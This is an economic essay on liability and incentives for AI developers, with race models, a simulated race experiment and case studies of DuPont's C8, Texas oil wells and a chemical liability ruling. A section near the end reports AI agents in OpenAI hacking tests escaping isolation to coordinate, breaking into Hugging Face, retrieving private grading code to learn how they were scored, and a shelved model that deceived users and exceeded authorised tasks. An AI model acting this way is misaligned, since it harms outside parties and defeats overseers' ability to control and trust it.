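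Weil (2024), who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that the chance of a company being held liable for some harms is close to zero. For example, the use of AI to spread misinformation or interfere in elections is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim. A developer might also publish details of a model that help slower rivals catch up, and the leading developers may then hurry and take less care. If this led to an accident at another company, no court could reasonably make the developer that published the details pay for it.

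Weil points out that victims abroad may win a judgment in their own courts and still collect nothing if the developer has few assets in their country. People who are not yet born cannot sue at all. These exclusions do not further reduce the company's expected cost in the $10 trillion example, because even if only $1 trillion of the harm fell on living people in the company's own country, their claims would be twice its assets. The exclusions matter more for smaller harms. If a product did $400 billion of damage, three quarters of it to people who could not collect, a company with $500 billion would face claims of only $100 billion.

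Liability also has little influence on governments. Many are immune from liability suits, and Weil adds that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. The estimate would therefore be of little use for an AI laboratory that a government had taken over.

### Delay and the people who decide

The later the harm comes, the smaller the company's share of the expected cost. If the harm took 40 years to appear instead of 20, the company's expected cost would fall to $5.5 million and its share of society's cost to about 0.1%.

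The calculation for society also depends on a disputed discount rate, but is not very sensitive to it. The $1 billion precaution is worth buying for society at any rate below about 8.4%.

The managers who decide may discount future losses even more heavily than the company does. Suppose a chief executive has a 10% chance of leaving in any year and gives no weight to what happens afterwards. The executive has a 12% chance of still being there after 20 years, so the company's $37 million counts as only $4.5 million to that executive. Share prices can correct this. If investors foresee a liability, the shares fall now, and an executive who owns shares loses money immediately. But this works only if investors know about the danger, and the executive has a reason to hide it from them.

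### Which factor matters most

Each row below makes one change to the original example, except for the last, which makes all three.

| Change | Company's expected cost | Increase | Share of society's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $37 million | – | 0.6% |
| Courts are certain to hold it liable | $74 million | 2 times | 1.1% |
| The company discounts at 2% | $168 million | 4.5 times | 2.5% |
| The company could pay the full $10 trillion | $743 million | 20 times | 11% |
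| All three | $6.7 billion | 181 times | 100% |

The company's limited assets matter most here, but removing that limit would not be enough to make it buy the precaution. Even if the company could pay for all the harm, the precaution would save it $372 million, because it only halves the risk, and would cost $1 billion. Making liability certain as well would raise the saving to $743 million. The company would buy the precaution if it could pay in full and also discounted at society's rate, because the saving would then be $1.7 billion.

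This ranking is specific to the example and can easily change. If the chance of a successful claim were 2% instead of 50%, making success certain would multiply the company's expected cost by 50, and obscure causation would matter more than limited assets. For a smaller disaster, the company might be able to pay in full. Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion, a quarter of the assets in the example. A company facing a harm of that size would bear 11% of the expected cost, and delay would account for more of the shortfall than the chance of a claim failing. Anyone using the estimate should therefore redo it for the specific risk before choosing a remedy.

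### Adding a rival

Precautions also take time, so a company with competitors may lose business. Suppose the extra testing gives the company a 10% chance of losing $50 billion in business to a rival that releases first. This expected loss of $5 billion raises the precaution's cost to the company from $1 billion to $6 billion. Society loses much less, because the rival serves the same customers.

Even if the company bore all of the harm and discounted at society's rate, the precaution would save it $3.4 billion, less than the $6 billion it would cost. A race can therefore lead a company to skip a precaution that it would otherwise have taken under full liability.

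*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

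A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because it makes a difference only if the AI works. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain, *εse*/*µ*, equals the loss, *ε*/*n*. This happens at

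*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at complete safety if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth. The chance of disaster is 50% in the first case and 80% in the second.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* equal to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

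| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger wherever there is any. Having more teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins when there are many teams.

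In this model, publishing capability scores could make a race more dangerous, even though openness usually seems to promote safety. A leader who knows nothing about its rival has no reason to cut precautions, but learning that the rival is close behind gives it one. However, the model does not include inspectors or agreements, which may need the same information to work.

The percentages come from a hypothetical race and are not a forecast for AI, but they show that danger can arise without the kind of externality in the mill example. Only the competitors in the race could suffer from the disaster, and each takes its own loss fully into account.

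### Why a shared ruin may not deter

It seems obvious that a large enough disaster would make rivals stop. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no effect at all. Tan models two rivals, which could be countries or companies, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the mental work people can). Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The symbols are:

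- *V*, the value of the technology if it works safely
- *π*, the probability that it does
- *D*, the loss that each rival suffers if it does not
- *I*, the leader's cost of deploying
- *S*, the follower's share of *V*

The two payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because a ruined world is as bad for the follower as for the leader. When a rival subtracts one payoff from the other to decide whether to go first, *D* disappears. Going first is better whenever

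*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

Suppose the technology is worth $500 billion to the company that deploys it first and nothing to the follower, and has a 90% chance of being safe. Deployment costs $100 billion, and ruin would cost each rival $10 trillion. The leader expects to gain $450 billion from success but lose $1 trillion from possible ruin and $100 billion on deployment, for a net loss of $650 billion. The follower faces the same risk of ruin and expects to lose $1 trillion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers leading to following by $350 billion. If ruin cost each rival $20 trillion, the leader would expect to lose $1.65 trillion and the follower $2 trillion, but the difference would still be $350 billion.

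A developer with no rival would deploy only if the technology were worth more than $1.2 trillion, but a developer in a race would deploy if it were worth more than $111 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". It widens as *D* grows, because a worse disaster raises the first value but doesn't change the second. A planner who added up the losses of both rivals would wait until the technology was worth $2.3 trillion. The planner in the model ignores losses to the rest of the world, so this figure is too low if anyone else would suffer.

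The result depends on a strong assumption: the other side will certainly deploy, with the same chance of ruin, if this one waits. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which holding fire preserves the peace and a more destructive war is therefore a better deterrent. An AI race could resemble the standoff if rivals had some hope of mutual restraint. Suppose there is a probability *z* that the rival deploys when the developer waits. With *S* at zero, going first is then better only if

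*πV* − *I* > (1 − *z*)(1 − *π*)*D*

In the example, the developer should go first only if it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to deploy. If ruin cost $20 trillion, that threshold would rise to 82.5%. So *D* affects the decision again whenever waiting might prevent the disaster.

Other work on AI races supports this conclusion. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a worse disaster makes losing to a rival relatively less bad, which lowers *e* and raises safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists large shared losses among five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate. The others are trust, large shared gains, little to lose if a partner breaks its word, and little to gain from breaking one's own. Tan mentions a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the loss from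 ruin exceeds the advantage of going first, but replies that the model describes a choice made before the race begins. Whether a real race has passed that point depends largely on what each developer believes about the others.

The assumption that the follower gets nothing is also questionable. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants to a market can learn from the leader's research and face clearer rules, and that some studies find these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They also suggest that AI companies may be competing to stay ahead rather than to win a final prize. Either possibility would weaken the pressure in Tan's model.

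### Liability posted in advance

Because the shared loss cancels out, Tan proposes adding one that only the leader bears. Suppose a regulator requires a developer to hand over a sum *K* before deployment and to forfeit it if the system proves unsafe. The leader's payoff then includes a further loss of (1 − *π*)*K*, which the follower does not share. With *S* at zero, going first is better only if

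*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*K*) / *π*

The threshold now rises with the size of the deposit and reaches the planner's level when *K* equals 2*D*, the combined loss of the two rivals. In the example that is $20 trillion, which Tan accepts nobody could post. A smaller deposit still discourages some deployments, but stopping the one in the example would take $3.5 trillion.

Tan's written proposal requires a much smaller deposit than this formula implies. A developer that deploys without an independent safety certificate forfeits the deposit whether or not anything goes wrong, rather than only in the one case in ten where the system is unsafe. A deposit of $350 billion would then be enough to stop the deployment in the example, and $2 trillion would match the planner's threshold. Someone other than the developer has to hold the money beforehand, since a court can't collect damages after the end of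 civilisation. The scheme also depends heavily on careful certification, because a developer with a careless certifier would get its deposit back and face no extra deterrent.

Sharing the prize reduces how much a developer loses by coming second. If the follower were guaranteed about 48% of the value in the example, the race would no longer push either rival to deploy earlier than the planner would. Tan considers this a necessary complement to liability, because a developer that fears losing everything may accept even a very large forfeit.

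### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more in the round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the experiment's currency, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

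A player who made unsafe choices and then won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 90% maximum, two players who always chose safely would expect to earn about 59 units each, while two who never did would expect about 7 each.

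The analysis covered 338 participants. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A separate test of each person's taste for gambling did not predict their choices. The evidence from the 10% group is weaker because the researchers added that group after seeing how the first participants behaved. In simple comparisons, that group chose unsafe development more often than the other two, but the difference is not statistically significant in the fuller analysis.

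Players' choices were more closely linked to their rival's moves and position. In one of the fuller models, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was less stable. Both findings come from exploratory analysis that the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. In the preregistered model, the effect of the rival's last move was smaller and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.057). Because each choice also depended on everything earlier in the race, these patterns do not prove that one player's risk-taking caused the other's.

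The experiment tested behaviour under competition, not externalities, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. It also had no comparison group of people working alone, so it cannot show how much risk the race itself added. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the estimate. A cost-benefit calculation assumes that people become steadily more careful as their own expected loss rises, and the results suggest that people in a race may not. It is unknown how far this applies to companies with expert staff and billions of dollars at stake.

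### What the calculation leaves out

The estimate counts only harm, but a precaution can also delay benefits. If the $1 billion precaution delayed a product and its users lost more than $2.4 billion in benefits as a result, the precaution would not be worthwhile for society either.

Companies also care about their reputation. Askell and colleagues observe that unsafe products can drive away customers and bring lawsuits and burdensome regulation, which gives a company with a long horizon a reason to invest in safety. This incentive works best when customers can judge the product and are the ones at risk. Few customers can judge how safe a complex AI system is, and some of the people it harms may not be customers.

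Reputational damage could at most double the company's expected cost from the catastrophe itself, from $37 million to $74 million. The $500 billion already includes everything the owners could lose, so reputational damage can't add to it, but it could make the loss certain where a court might have failed to impose it. Reputation matters much more if the same weakness could also cause smaller, earlier accidents. The precaution would pay for itself if it also removed a 1% chance of losing $110 billion next year. A company is therefore most likely to neglect precautions that help only against the rare disaster.

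Employees can impose a cost on the company immediately by resigning. If skipping the precaution drove out 20 researchers who would each cost $50 million to replace, the $1 billion replacement cost would cancel out the savings. Askell and colleagues note that employees of technology companies have already shown concern about the social effects of their work. Resignation has a drawback as a form of pressure, though, because the people who leave may be the most cautious.

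Founders and investors also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, think it implausible that companies care only about money. They treat that assumption as a worst case because they think other motives rarely push against responsible development. They also warn that people who are treated as caring only about profit may begin to act that way.

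Tan's model shows how good motives could instead lead a company to speed up. Suppose a founder believes that their own system has a 90% chance of being safe and a rival's has only 85%. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, that five-point difference makes preventing the rival from going first appear to be worth an extra $500 billion. This more than doubles the $350 billion advantage of leading in the earlier example, and the extra amount grows with the size of the possible loss. Two rivals can both reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about who is safer. In a milder version of this reasoning, the founder need not believe their own system is safer. Friedman quotes Elon Musk as having held back on AI until he concluded that it would happen with or without him. A founder's sincere fear of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the company will slow down.

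## Checking the estimate against how companies have behaved

If companies take less care when others would pay for the damage, they should do more to prevent harm when a law makes them pay and less when a law shields them. Legislatures and courts have made both kinds of change, so economists can study how companies responded.

### Texas makes oil producers insure themselves

An oil well that has stopped producing can leak into groundwater until someone seals, or plugs, it. If the producer has gone out of business, the job falls to the state, and the industry calls the well an orphan. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to hold a bond or similar cover against environmental costs it could not pay. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that insurers charged each producer according to its finances and safety record.

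Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the effect. Few of the producers could have paid for a serious accident themselves. Three in five had revenue below about $251,000 a year, while Boomhower estimates that contaminating one water source costs about $4.3 million.

The rule took effect for each producer when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not delay it. About 15% of them left the industry that year, compared with 9% the year before and under 6% the year after. Of the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth, whose exit rate was the same as the year before.

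The number of wells orphaned each month by producers leaving the industry fell from about 16 to about 3. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65%, and violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The drop is 51% when neighbouring Louisiana, where the law did not apply, is used as a comparison.

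The blowout figure is the least certain of these. Half the accident records had no permit number linking them to a driller, so Boomhower had to use statewide totals and couldn't tell whose behaviour changed. The other results fit the theory closely. Small drillers committed fewer violations after the law, while large ones did not change, and the drillers with the worst environmental records tended to leave. Most of their production passed to larger companies with better records. The rule seems to have reduced both problems in Shavell's model, too little care and too many risky operations.

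The neglected precaution, plugging wells, also cost little compared with the harm it prevented. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does about $111,000 of damage to groundwater and the climate, whereas Texas paid about $14,300 on average to plug one. Most of the damage estimate comes from a survey of what households would pay to avoid contaminated water, and Boomhower warns that it depends on many strong assumptions. Even if the groundwater figure were five times too high, plugging would still have been worthwhile at Texas's average cost. Plugging can cost more, though, and *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (US National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) gives a typical range of $20,000 to $180,000.

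A producer that can afford to plug a well may be able to avoid the cost by selling the well. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not changed hands. The gap was about 9 points between idle wells that large companies had sold to small ones and those that large companies had kept.

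Some of these sales may have been efficient, because a small company with low overheads can keep a poor well going for longer. NBER reports that wells sold to small companies were more likely to stay in production. But low-value wells were also the most likely to be sold, and they tended to go to companies smaller than the seller, which is what we would also expect if owners were trying to avoid the clean-up bill.

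### A court shields parent companies

The US Supreme Court changed the incentives in the other direction in 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*. The 1980 federal law known as Superfund lets the government make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million. If the polluter is an insolvent subsidiary, the government may try to collect from its parent. Some appeals courts had allowed this whenever the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. The Supreme Court limited it to parents that had directly operated the polluting plant.

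Other appeals courts already used a narrow test, so the ruling changed little for plants in their regions. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used those plants as a comparison group. Its data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. It compared affected plants with others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

In the five years after the ruling, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, so higher production does not explain the increase. But the plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as one would expect, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay. Investors seem to have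 understood the value of this protection from liability, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the oral arguments.

The study measures pounds of chemicals rather than damage to health, and it estimates a change rather than the total shortfall in prevention. An increase of 5% to 9% is fairly modest. These plants evidently had other reasons to limit pollution, including regulation and the subsidiary's own liability.

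Companies can also shield themselves from liability by putting polluting activities in subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *new study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence than the Bestfoods study, because groups with dirtier businesses may choose to have more layers.

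A company can go further and leave the dangerous work to separate small firms. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that a long delay between exposure and illness makes this especially attractive, because a small firm can close before its workers fall ill. Using a regression on data from across the US economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small companies entered risky industries.

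However, small companies start up for many reasons, and later evidence is more mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared US states that introduced strict liability for pollution at different times, and found that it made accidental toxic releases rarer and less severe. Small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. Avoidance seems to reduce the effect of liability without eliminating it.

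### DuPont and C8

Limited assets can't explain what DuPont did. It was one of the largest companies in the United States, with a distinguished board and a reputation for thinking long term. Shapira and Zingales (2026) chose it for *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* because, in theory, such a company would be among the least likely to cause serious harm. They could also reconstruct what its managers knew, because lawsuits had made thousands of its internal documents public.

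From 1951 DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s DuPont knew that C8 killed dogs, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers and found eye and nostril defects in two. It moved its female workers out of the C8 unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours.

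In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant, and tests found C8 in it. That May the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it but install an incinerator to destroy the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on as before, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

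Shapira and Zingales worked out what the choices were worth in 1984.

| | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from using C8 until 2013 | About $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of people living nearby | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements up to 2017 | About $100 million |
| Building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only six diseases that an independent science panel linked to C8, and it leaves out environmental damage. Even so, the incinerator would have been worth its cost to society if it had prevented just 5% of that harm.

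The incinerator would have saved the company money only if the chance of having to pay the penalty was above 19% (the incinerator's $18.8 million cost divided by the $100 million penalty). If the chance was 10%, the expected penalty was $10 million, and the incinerator would have lost the shareholders nearly $9 million.

The penalties look small because they came so late. In nominal dollars, they totaled more than $1.1 billion, including a settlement of about $671 million in 2017 and roughly $474 million in payments and commitments from 2005. Shapira and Zingales discount them at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on US Treasury bills in 1984. At that rate, the 2017 settlement was worth about $31 million in 1984, less than half the 1984 value of the smaller sum from 2005. Even if DuPont had been certain to pay, it would have borne only 27% of the harm.

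Did its managers think the chance was below 19%? Nobody knows, but Shapira and Zingales argue that it is hard to imagine otherwise, because DuPont paid only after a series of unlikely events:

- The neighbours who first sued found, through a family connection, a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew how to search their files.
- DuPont staff had written frank emails without realising that the company's servers kept them.
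- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The lawyers spent settlement money on blood tests and interviews, which led to a health study of about 65,000 people and made the later claims much stronger.

Four independent events with a 50% chance each have a joint chance of about 6%, but this is only the chance of DuPont being caught in that particular way. A whistleblower, a university laboratory or a more determined regulator might have exposed it instead. If there were four independent routes to exposure, each with about a 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 23%, which is enough to justify the incinerator. The calculation also leaves out reputational losses and any penalties after 2017. Another $1 billion paid in 2025 would add only about $22 million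 to the 1984 figure and lower the break-even chance to about 15%.

The earlier question about AI developers, whether they are ignorant or badly motivated, also applies to DuPont's managers. The documents contain no clear decision to harm anyone. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of C8 was not a health hazard. But company insiders were also calling C8 their "number one legal issue". When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study its effects further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". They chose to remain ignorant of some of the risks, which was profitable while nobody outside the company knew what to look for.

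DuPont's treatment of its own workers is perhaps the best evidence that incentives mattered. It set strict exposure limits for them and moved women out of the C8 unit at the first sign of birth defects. The 1984 memo mentioned no limit for the people drinking the water. When the company later found that C8 levels in the area exceeded its own community guideline of 1 part per billion, it replaced that guideline with one of 150 parts per billion.

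Leaded petrol did far more harm, with much less secrecy. General Motors began selling a lead additive in 1923 to stop engines knocking, and workers making it died of lead poisoning the following year. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no grounds for a ban in 1926 but asked for more research, which the industry largely funded over the next forty years. The United States began to phase out lead in the 1970s and banned it in petrol for road vehicles from 1996. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost some 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, or 2.6 each. People had argued publicly about the danger since the 1920s, so publicity alone was not enough to prevent the harm. A child with lead in their blood could not show whose petrol it came from, so the companies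 had little reason to expect to pay for the harm.

### Reputation, customers, staff and shareholders

A company can have reasons to prevent harm even if no court will make it pay. Economists most often mention reputation, but the evidence for it is weak when the victims are outsiders. In the research that Shapira and Zingales review, companies lose little reputation by harming third parties, compared with cheating their customers or investors.

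Delay weakened it further at DuPont. By 2003, when the press took a serious interest in C8, 19 of the 29 people on the 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage for the executives who appear in the internal documents and found mentions of only the chief medical officer, whose department had wanted to stop using C8. The chief executive who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s later chaired Bank of America and Shell, both of which cited his commitment to sustainability.

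Reputation can influence companies faster when the harm is visible and affects everyone. DuPont stopped making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer while it was still using C8, and its chief executive of the late 1980s won lasting praise for the decision to stop.

Customers sometimes turn against a company after a pollution scandal, but they have little reason to do so before one. People who bought Teflon pans got a better pan, and nearly all of them lived far from the plant. Losing a supplier didn't stop DuPont from using C8 either. When 3M said in the early 2000s that it would stop supplying the chemical, DuPont started making its own.

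Staff know about a danger earlier than customers do. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. At DuPont, the medical and legal staff who favoured stopping lost the argument, and the public heard nothing about it for years. One of its lawyers complained in emails that the company would rather "save some money" than do the right thing. The emails did no good at the time but later helped the victims win in court.

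Investors who own shares in nearly every large company have a different reason for caution. They gain nothing when one of their companies takes business from another, and they lose when one damages the rest. In the earlier AI example, extra testing gave the developer a 10% chance of losing $50 billion of business to a rival, but an investor with equal stakes in both would lose nothing overall if that happened.

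Such an investor would also bear more of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a fifth of the $10 trillion of harm took the form of lower profits at other listed companies. Shareholders as a group would lose $2 trillion, even if no court found anyone liable. At the same 0.1% probability and 10% discount rate, their expected loss would be about $297 million, eight times the developer's $37 million. Halving the risk would still be worth only about $149 million to them, much less than the $1 billion it would cost. The other four fifths of the harm would fall on people in ways share prices don't reflect.

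There is some evidence that these investors have an effect. Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, found that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held larger stakes later emitted less carbon. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as the investors preferring companies that were already becoming cleaner. But the Bestfoods ruling increased pollution most at plants with publicly traded parents, where one would expect diversified shareholders to have the most influence. Akey and Appel suggest that executive pay may be the reason, since the increase came from companies whose managers gained from a more volatile share price.

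### What AI developers have done so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, even though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

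Hugging Face had no part in the test, so the break-in was an externality. The victim of an intrusion has to find out what the attackers reached, repair its systems and reassure its users, and bears those costs unless somebody compensates it. OpenAI also bore some of the harm. Five agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to OpenAI's own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in the newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California has since sued the company.

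The feedback came much faster than it did with C8. An outside investigation appeared within weeks and a lawsuit within four months, while the managers responsible were presumably still in their jobs. The victim of the attack was also a technology company, which is far better able to notice harm and trace its source than a farmer with sick cattle. OpenAI therefore had reasons that DuPont's managers lacked in 1984 to prevent a repeat.

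Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, two months after the break-in. The company had planned to launch it in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

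This is evidence against the simplest version of the diagnosis, in which a developer in a race releases whatever it has. OpenAI held the model back even though it had competitors and had announced no catastrophe that forced it to. It did well here on a measure suggested in an earlier section, which is how a company responds when its own tests go badly.

But it is hard to say how much of that was concern for outsiders. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so customers would have been among the first harmed. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the break-in. And the delay was short, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. A harder test would be a model that customers liked and that put only other people at risk. Developers' calls for slower development are weaker evidence than a shelved model, since a developer gives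 up little by making them.

Safety spending is hard to check because accounting rules require listed companies to disclose their total research spending, but not the part that goes on safety. Promises are not a reliable substitute. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that computing power. Even a published total for safety spending would be difficult to interpret, since safety research and capability research overlap, and a company with a very large safety budget could still leave out worthwhile precautions.

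No AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe the estimate covers, but a clean record is very weak evidence about the size of a tail risk. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one. A developer with a 0.1% chance each year has a 99.5% chance. The second developer's annual risk is one-tenth of the first's, but after five years both would probably have clean records.

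How developers handle smaller incidents is also an unreliable guide to how they will handle the risk of a disaster. The break-in and the failed tests quickly gave OpenAI visible evidence about its own systems, and the company had enough assets for a lawsuit over an incident of that size to matter. A disaster that bankrupted the company, or appeared after twenty years, would not give it the same warning or make it pay for all the harm. Fixing the weaknesses behind small incidents may still reduce the larger risk, if the same faults would cause both. How much the causes overlap is a technical question about AI systems and can't be inferred from a company's past conduct.

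## Designing liability for harms that are huge, late or beyond compensation

Texas oil producers took more care when the law made them cover the damage they caused, and chemical plants took less care when a court shielded their parent companies from liability. The details of a liability rule therefore affect how careful companies are. Whoever writes one has to decide who pays, whether being careful is a defence, which harms count, how large the damages should be and how long victims have to sue.

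### Who pays

Suppose a business's AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers. The developer built the agent, but the business gave it instructions and access. Economists usually recommend holding liable whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If 10,000 businesses would each have to spend $2,000 a year supervising the agent, or $20 million in total, and the developer could prevent the same break-ins for $5 million, the developer should pay. But if one business deliberately ordered a break-in that no affordable safeguard would have stopped, that business should pay.

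When the developer and the customer can both pay damages, it matters less than it seems which of them the law holds liable, because they can agree in their contract to split the cost differently. The choice matters a great deal when the customer is judgment-proof (unable to pay damages), because making only that customer liable would deter neither the customer nor the developer.

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American law has few precedents on who must pay for damage by a rogue AI agent, or on how careful developers have to be. Nuclear law offers one model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm that intruders cause if its security was inadequate. They think AI developers should have a similar responsibility for misuse of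 their systems.

A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a separate test for each. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

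When harm appears late, victims may be unable to tell who made the product that hurt them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed tumours years after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, and could not find out which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. This was reasonable for pills made to the same formula, but AI models differ in how dangerous they are, so under the same rule a careful developer with many customers would pay for harm caused by a careless one with few.

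### Negligence and strict liability compared

Most American liability for accidents depends on negligence, so the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Reasonable care can require more than normal practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer therefore can't excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its rivals lack it too.

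Strict liability, under which being careful is no defence, can lead a company to take the same care as a negligence standard would. The two standards differ in how much of the activity they lead the company to do.

Suppose a developer could sell an agent in four industries, where it would earn $10 million, $7 million, $3 million and $2 million before paying for any care or damages. Without care, the agent would cause an expected $6 million of harm to outsiders in each industry. Care costs $1 million per industry and halves the expected harm.

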